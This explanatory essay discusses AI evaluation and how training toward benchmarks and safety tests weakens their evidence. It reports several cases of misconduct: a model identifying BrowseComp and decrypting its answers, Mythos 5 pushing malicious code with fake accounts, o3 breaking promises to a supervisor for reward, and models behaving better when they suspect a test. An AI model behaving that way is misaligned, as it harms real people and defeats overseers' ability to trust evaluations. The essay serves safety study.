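It therefore makes more sense to judge what developers claim from a score than to ban training towards the test, which evaluators could not reliably detect anyway. Cruz and Aji accept that some contests exist to measure how well people can adapt a system to a known task. To support a broader claim, a developer would need to disclose how it tested the model and what kinds of tasks it trained the model on, which the leading developers prefer to keep confidential.

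### Expert grading and unsolved problems

Some evaluators now test models on tasks that have no fixed answer. OpenAI's GDPval consists of professional tasks such as writing reports and preparing presentations. Experts write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers judge each piece of work as a whole. OpenAI says this kind of evaluation takes a lot of resources but is increasingly necessary.

Human grading is too slow to easily provide a reward for millions of attempts, which gives some protection against direct training. But developers can train a model to score well with an automated grader that imitates the experts, as Patel and AJ describe with HealthBench. OpenAI has also published 220 of GDPval's tasks, so other developers can see what to imitate. And reviewers can favour polished work with mistakes they don't notice.

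Unsolved problems protect better against recall, since there is no known solution to memorize. Epoch AI released a pilot version of a benchmark of open research problems in January 2026 and gives its reasons in *FrontierMath*. A program can check a proposed answer to each problem even though nobody knows the answer yet.

AI solved the first of these problems within months. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had published it as a conjecture in 2019 and failed several times to prove it. Brian had rated the problem "moderately interesting" and planned to publish the solution. Once he does, later models may be able to recall it, so a benchmark of this kind loses problems as models solve them.

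A developer can also train directly on an open problem if it has the checker. Epoch AI sells access to its checkers to help pay for the benchmark, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. If one company makes thousands of attempts at a problem and another makes one, their results do not show which has the better model.

Epoch AI's newer test, FrontierMath Erdős, therefore gives every model the same budget. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August, and models have to prove or disprove each one in the proof assistant Lean. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports results for five AI systems, tested with $300 per problem, or about $20,000 for a full run. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, solving two of the 68 problems. Nobody knows the highest possible score within that budget, so a model that stopped improving at 30%,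 for example, might have reached its own limit or solved every problem that can be solved for $300.

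## Safety tests as training targets

Most of the benchmarks discussed so far measure an ability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. Some safety tests do too, such as tests of whether a model can break into a computer network. Others measure a tendency, meaning what a model does when it has a choice, such as whether it admits that its program doesn't work. Training on similar tasks can make tests of dangerous abilities more informative, but tends to make tests of tendencies less informative.

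Reassuring results on safety tests are harder to rely on than worrying ones. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, and one that lies has shown that it will lie in at least some circumstances. But a model that fails to break in may only lack practice, and one that answers honestly may not have been tested in the circumstances where it would lie.

### Training before a test of ability

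Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The model solves 4 of 100 test tasks. The evaluator then trains a copy on 1,000 separate practice tasks, and the copy solves 55 of the 100. An ordinary user would get the original model's performance, but someone with the weights and a training budget could get the copy's. The score of 55 is therefore the better guide to whether publishing the weights would be safe.

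Premise 4 doesn't justify discounting the higher score here, because the evaluator wants to know what the model could be brought to do. The practice tasks must still exclude the test's items, since the model could otherwise recall the answers. The same effect occurs with harmless abilities, such as medical diagnosis, which Wang and Heckel tested.

If the trained copy had solved only 6 tasks, that would be much better evidence that the model lacked the ability than the original score of 4. It still wouldn't be proof, because the training recipe may have been poor or an attacker may have a larger budget.

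The training must also resemble the ability in question. In 2025, Anthropic argued that it had trained Claude Opus 4 so hard for reliable performance that the model could not easily have underperformed on purpose. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that Anthropic had not described this training. If the training had concentrated on short tasks, it would have done less to prevent underperformance on long ones.

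Tests of ability also saturate, and then they can't rule out much. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the results. METR judged from the available evidence that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

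Anthropic had faced the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Its tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

### Training before a test of honesty

Suppose some models claim that their code works when they haven't run it. An evaluator gives each model 50 coding tasks and counts the false claims. A model that lies on 20% of tasks has about a 1 in 70,000 chance (0.8^50) of completing all 50 without a lie, while a model that lies on 1% has a 61% chance (0.99^50). A clean result is therefore about 42,000 times as likely from the more honest model.

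Suppose the developer trains the dishonest model on similar tasks until it lies on only 1% of them. The model may have become more honest in general, or it may have become honest about code but still lie 20% of the time when it summarizes a failed experiment. It has a 61% chance of a clean result in either case, so the evaluator can't use the test to tell which happened.

The score is still accurate for coding tasks of this kind, which may be all that some customers need. But people usually run safety tests to learn about untested situations, some of which may be rare. Even without any training on the test, a model that behaves well in all of 300 test cases could still behave badly in up to 1% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. That would be up to 10,000 bad actions in a million tasks.

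### A model that serves its grader

Training can also teach a model a more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) calls this reward-seeking. The paper is by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for misaligned behaviour.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that finds a way to cheat on unit tests but solves the task properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice the cheating. This model is seeking reward without hacking. A game-playing program that drove a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, even though it had no concept of reward.

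When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that shares the developer's aims. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to make the model believe that the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want. Stating this conflict in the prompt is unreliable because the model may recognize the set-up. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the stated conflict as a test and wrote the code that, according to the prompt, users preferred.

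Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training on invented documents, such as news articles, company style guides and academic papers. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes the procedure:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops.
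2. Train a second copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.
4. Subtract the second copy's rate from the first's.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that favoured users over the grader would have a negative gap. The opposing preference is needed because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

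To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained a version of the same model to hack rewards. The method gave that version a gap of 86 points, against 33 for the original model.

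The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, though the strength of this trend varied between sets. Comparisons that left out the grader changed much less, so the training had not simply made the model more responsive to everyone's preferences.

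A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it could not finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

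The full results show that the late version's honesty depended much more than the earlier one's on what it thought the grader wanted. When the models expected a reward for honesty, the late version kept its promise 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the earlier one. An evaluator who saw only those figures would naturally conclude that training had made the model more honest.

The gaps are more informative than the separate percentages, because both sets of documents made the earlier version break fewer promises than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty. The gap also widened in a second test, about falsifying reports to regulators. These were intermediate versions of o3, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

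RLVR may not always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

If a model seeks reward, training it on a safety test may teach it only what that test rewards. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which alignment training, meant to make a model act as its developers intend, generalized significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

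### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A trait can spread during reinforcement learning even if the checker never looks for it, as long as it tends to occur in attempts that pass. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In a simplified form, its main term is

change in the trait's share ≈ step size × covariance(advantage, trait).

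Suppose four of eight attempts pass, giving each pass an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The model reasons about its grader in three of the passing attempts and one of the failures. The covariance between the advantage and this reasoning is (3 − 1) / 8 = 0.25. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises the share of attempts with this reasoning from 50% to about 52.5%, even though the checker graded only the answers. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits correlated with high reward became more common and those correlated with low reward became rarer.

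*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that spread traits. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Training on more environments can favor reward-seeking over narrower habits. If a developer runs 100,000 updates, divided evenly among 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one of them can benefit from 10,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it can benefit from only 100. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, so it can benefit from all 100,000 updates however many there are. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if the training was varied enough.

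But doing what the user intended also works across environments, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions. Reward-seeking gets more reward when an environment's checker accepts wrong work. The prediction is therefore most worrying for a developer that buys many kinds of environment and can't check them all carefully. It also creates an awkward trade-off, because varied training is an obvious remedy for a model whose abilities are concentrated around a few benchmarks.

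### When a model recognizes a test

A model that behaves well only when it expects to be graded must first notice that it is being tested. Anthropic found a clear case of a model noticing this on BrowseComp, an ability benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4.6 got answers from published benchmark material in 11 cases. Most involved ordinary leaks, such as questions quoted in papers, but in two the model guessed that it was being evaluated and worked out which benchmark it was.

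The Decoder describes one of these searches, in which Claude went through a list of known benchmarks and ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. Once it had identified BrowseComp, it found the encryption method and password in public code and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face.

When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic could correct the score this way because the questions have right answers that the model can find without the leaks. An evaluator can't correct a test of honesty in the same way, because there is no easy way to remove a model's suspicion that someone is watching.

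The UK's AISI faced this problem when it investigated Mythos 5. In July 2026, the institute gave the model internet access and a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

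AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation with several models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

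A made-up example shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose an older model attacks in 40% of runs and never mentions a test, while a newer one attacks in 10% of runs and mentions a test in 60%. If all the newer model's attacks occur in the runs where it doesn't mention a test, it attacks in 25% of those runs. The improvement when a model doesn't suspect a test might then be 15 points, rather than the 30-point difference between the overall rates.

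Even the 25% is uncertain, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the model wrote nothing about grading. The runs in which a model mentions a test may also differ from other runs in ways that affect its behaviour.

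Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, which would make an attack seem harmless. A developer might therefore argue that the attacks are weak evidence of how the model would treat real people.

That defence is weak here because the model had invalid reasons for thinking the targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

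### What depends on these results

Developers use both kinds of test to argue that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The second claim rests partly on Anthropic's own assessment of how its models behave. One listed limitation is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

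Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

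The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The argument that models are safe because their abilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk to be low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research. As that argument weakens, developers will have to rely more on tests of how models tend to behave. METR already doubted those tests in March. Its main disagreement with Anthropic's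 report on Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment (METR, 2026).

### Training on safety tests anyway

Despite these problems, a developer who finds that a model lies should usually train it to stop. Safety tests are meant to make models safer, and leaving a known fault in place to keep a test informative would defeat that purpose. Even a narrow fix protects people in the situations it covers. The training may also carry over to other situations, especially if it covers many kinds.

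The developer then needs other tests to find out how far the improvement extends. One option is to divide the test scenarios into groups before training and keep some groups out of it. Suppose a model behaves badly in 20% of cases in each of ten groups, and the developer trains it on six of them. The results could look like this:

| Effect of the training | Six groups used in training | Four groups kept out | Ordinary use |
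|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Improvement only on similar scenarios | 1% | 18% | 18% |
| Good behaviour whenever the model recognizes a test | 1% | 1% | 20% |

The groups kept out of training can expose a narrow fix if they differ in kind from the groups used in training. If all ten groups were about false claims in coding, good results on the last four would be weak evidence of honesty elsewhere. The developer must also avoid repeatedly using results on these four groups to choose between versions of the model. If the model does badly on one of the four and the developer trains on it, a new group must replace it.

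Keeping scenarios out of training does not reveal a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. In the table, that model looks better than the one that really improved. An evaluator would need to review what models do in ordinary use, or change the models' beliefs about their graders, as Højmark and colleagues did. They suggest the same technique could measure other tendencies that test awareness would otherwise hide. They also recommend checking models for reward-seeking during training rather than after release.
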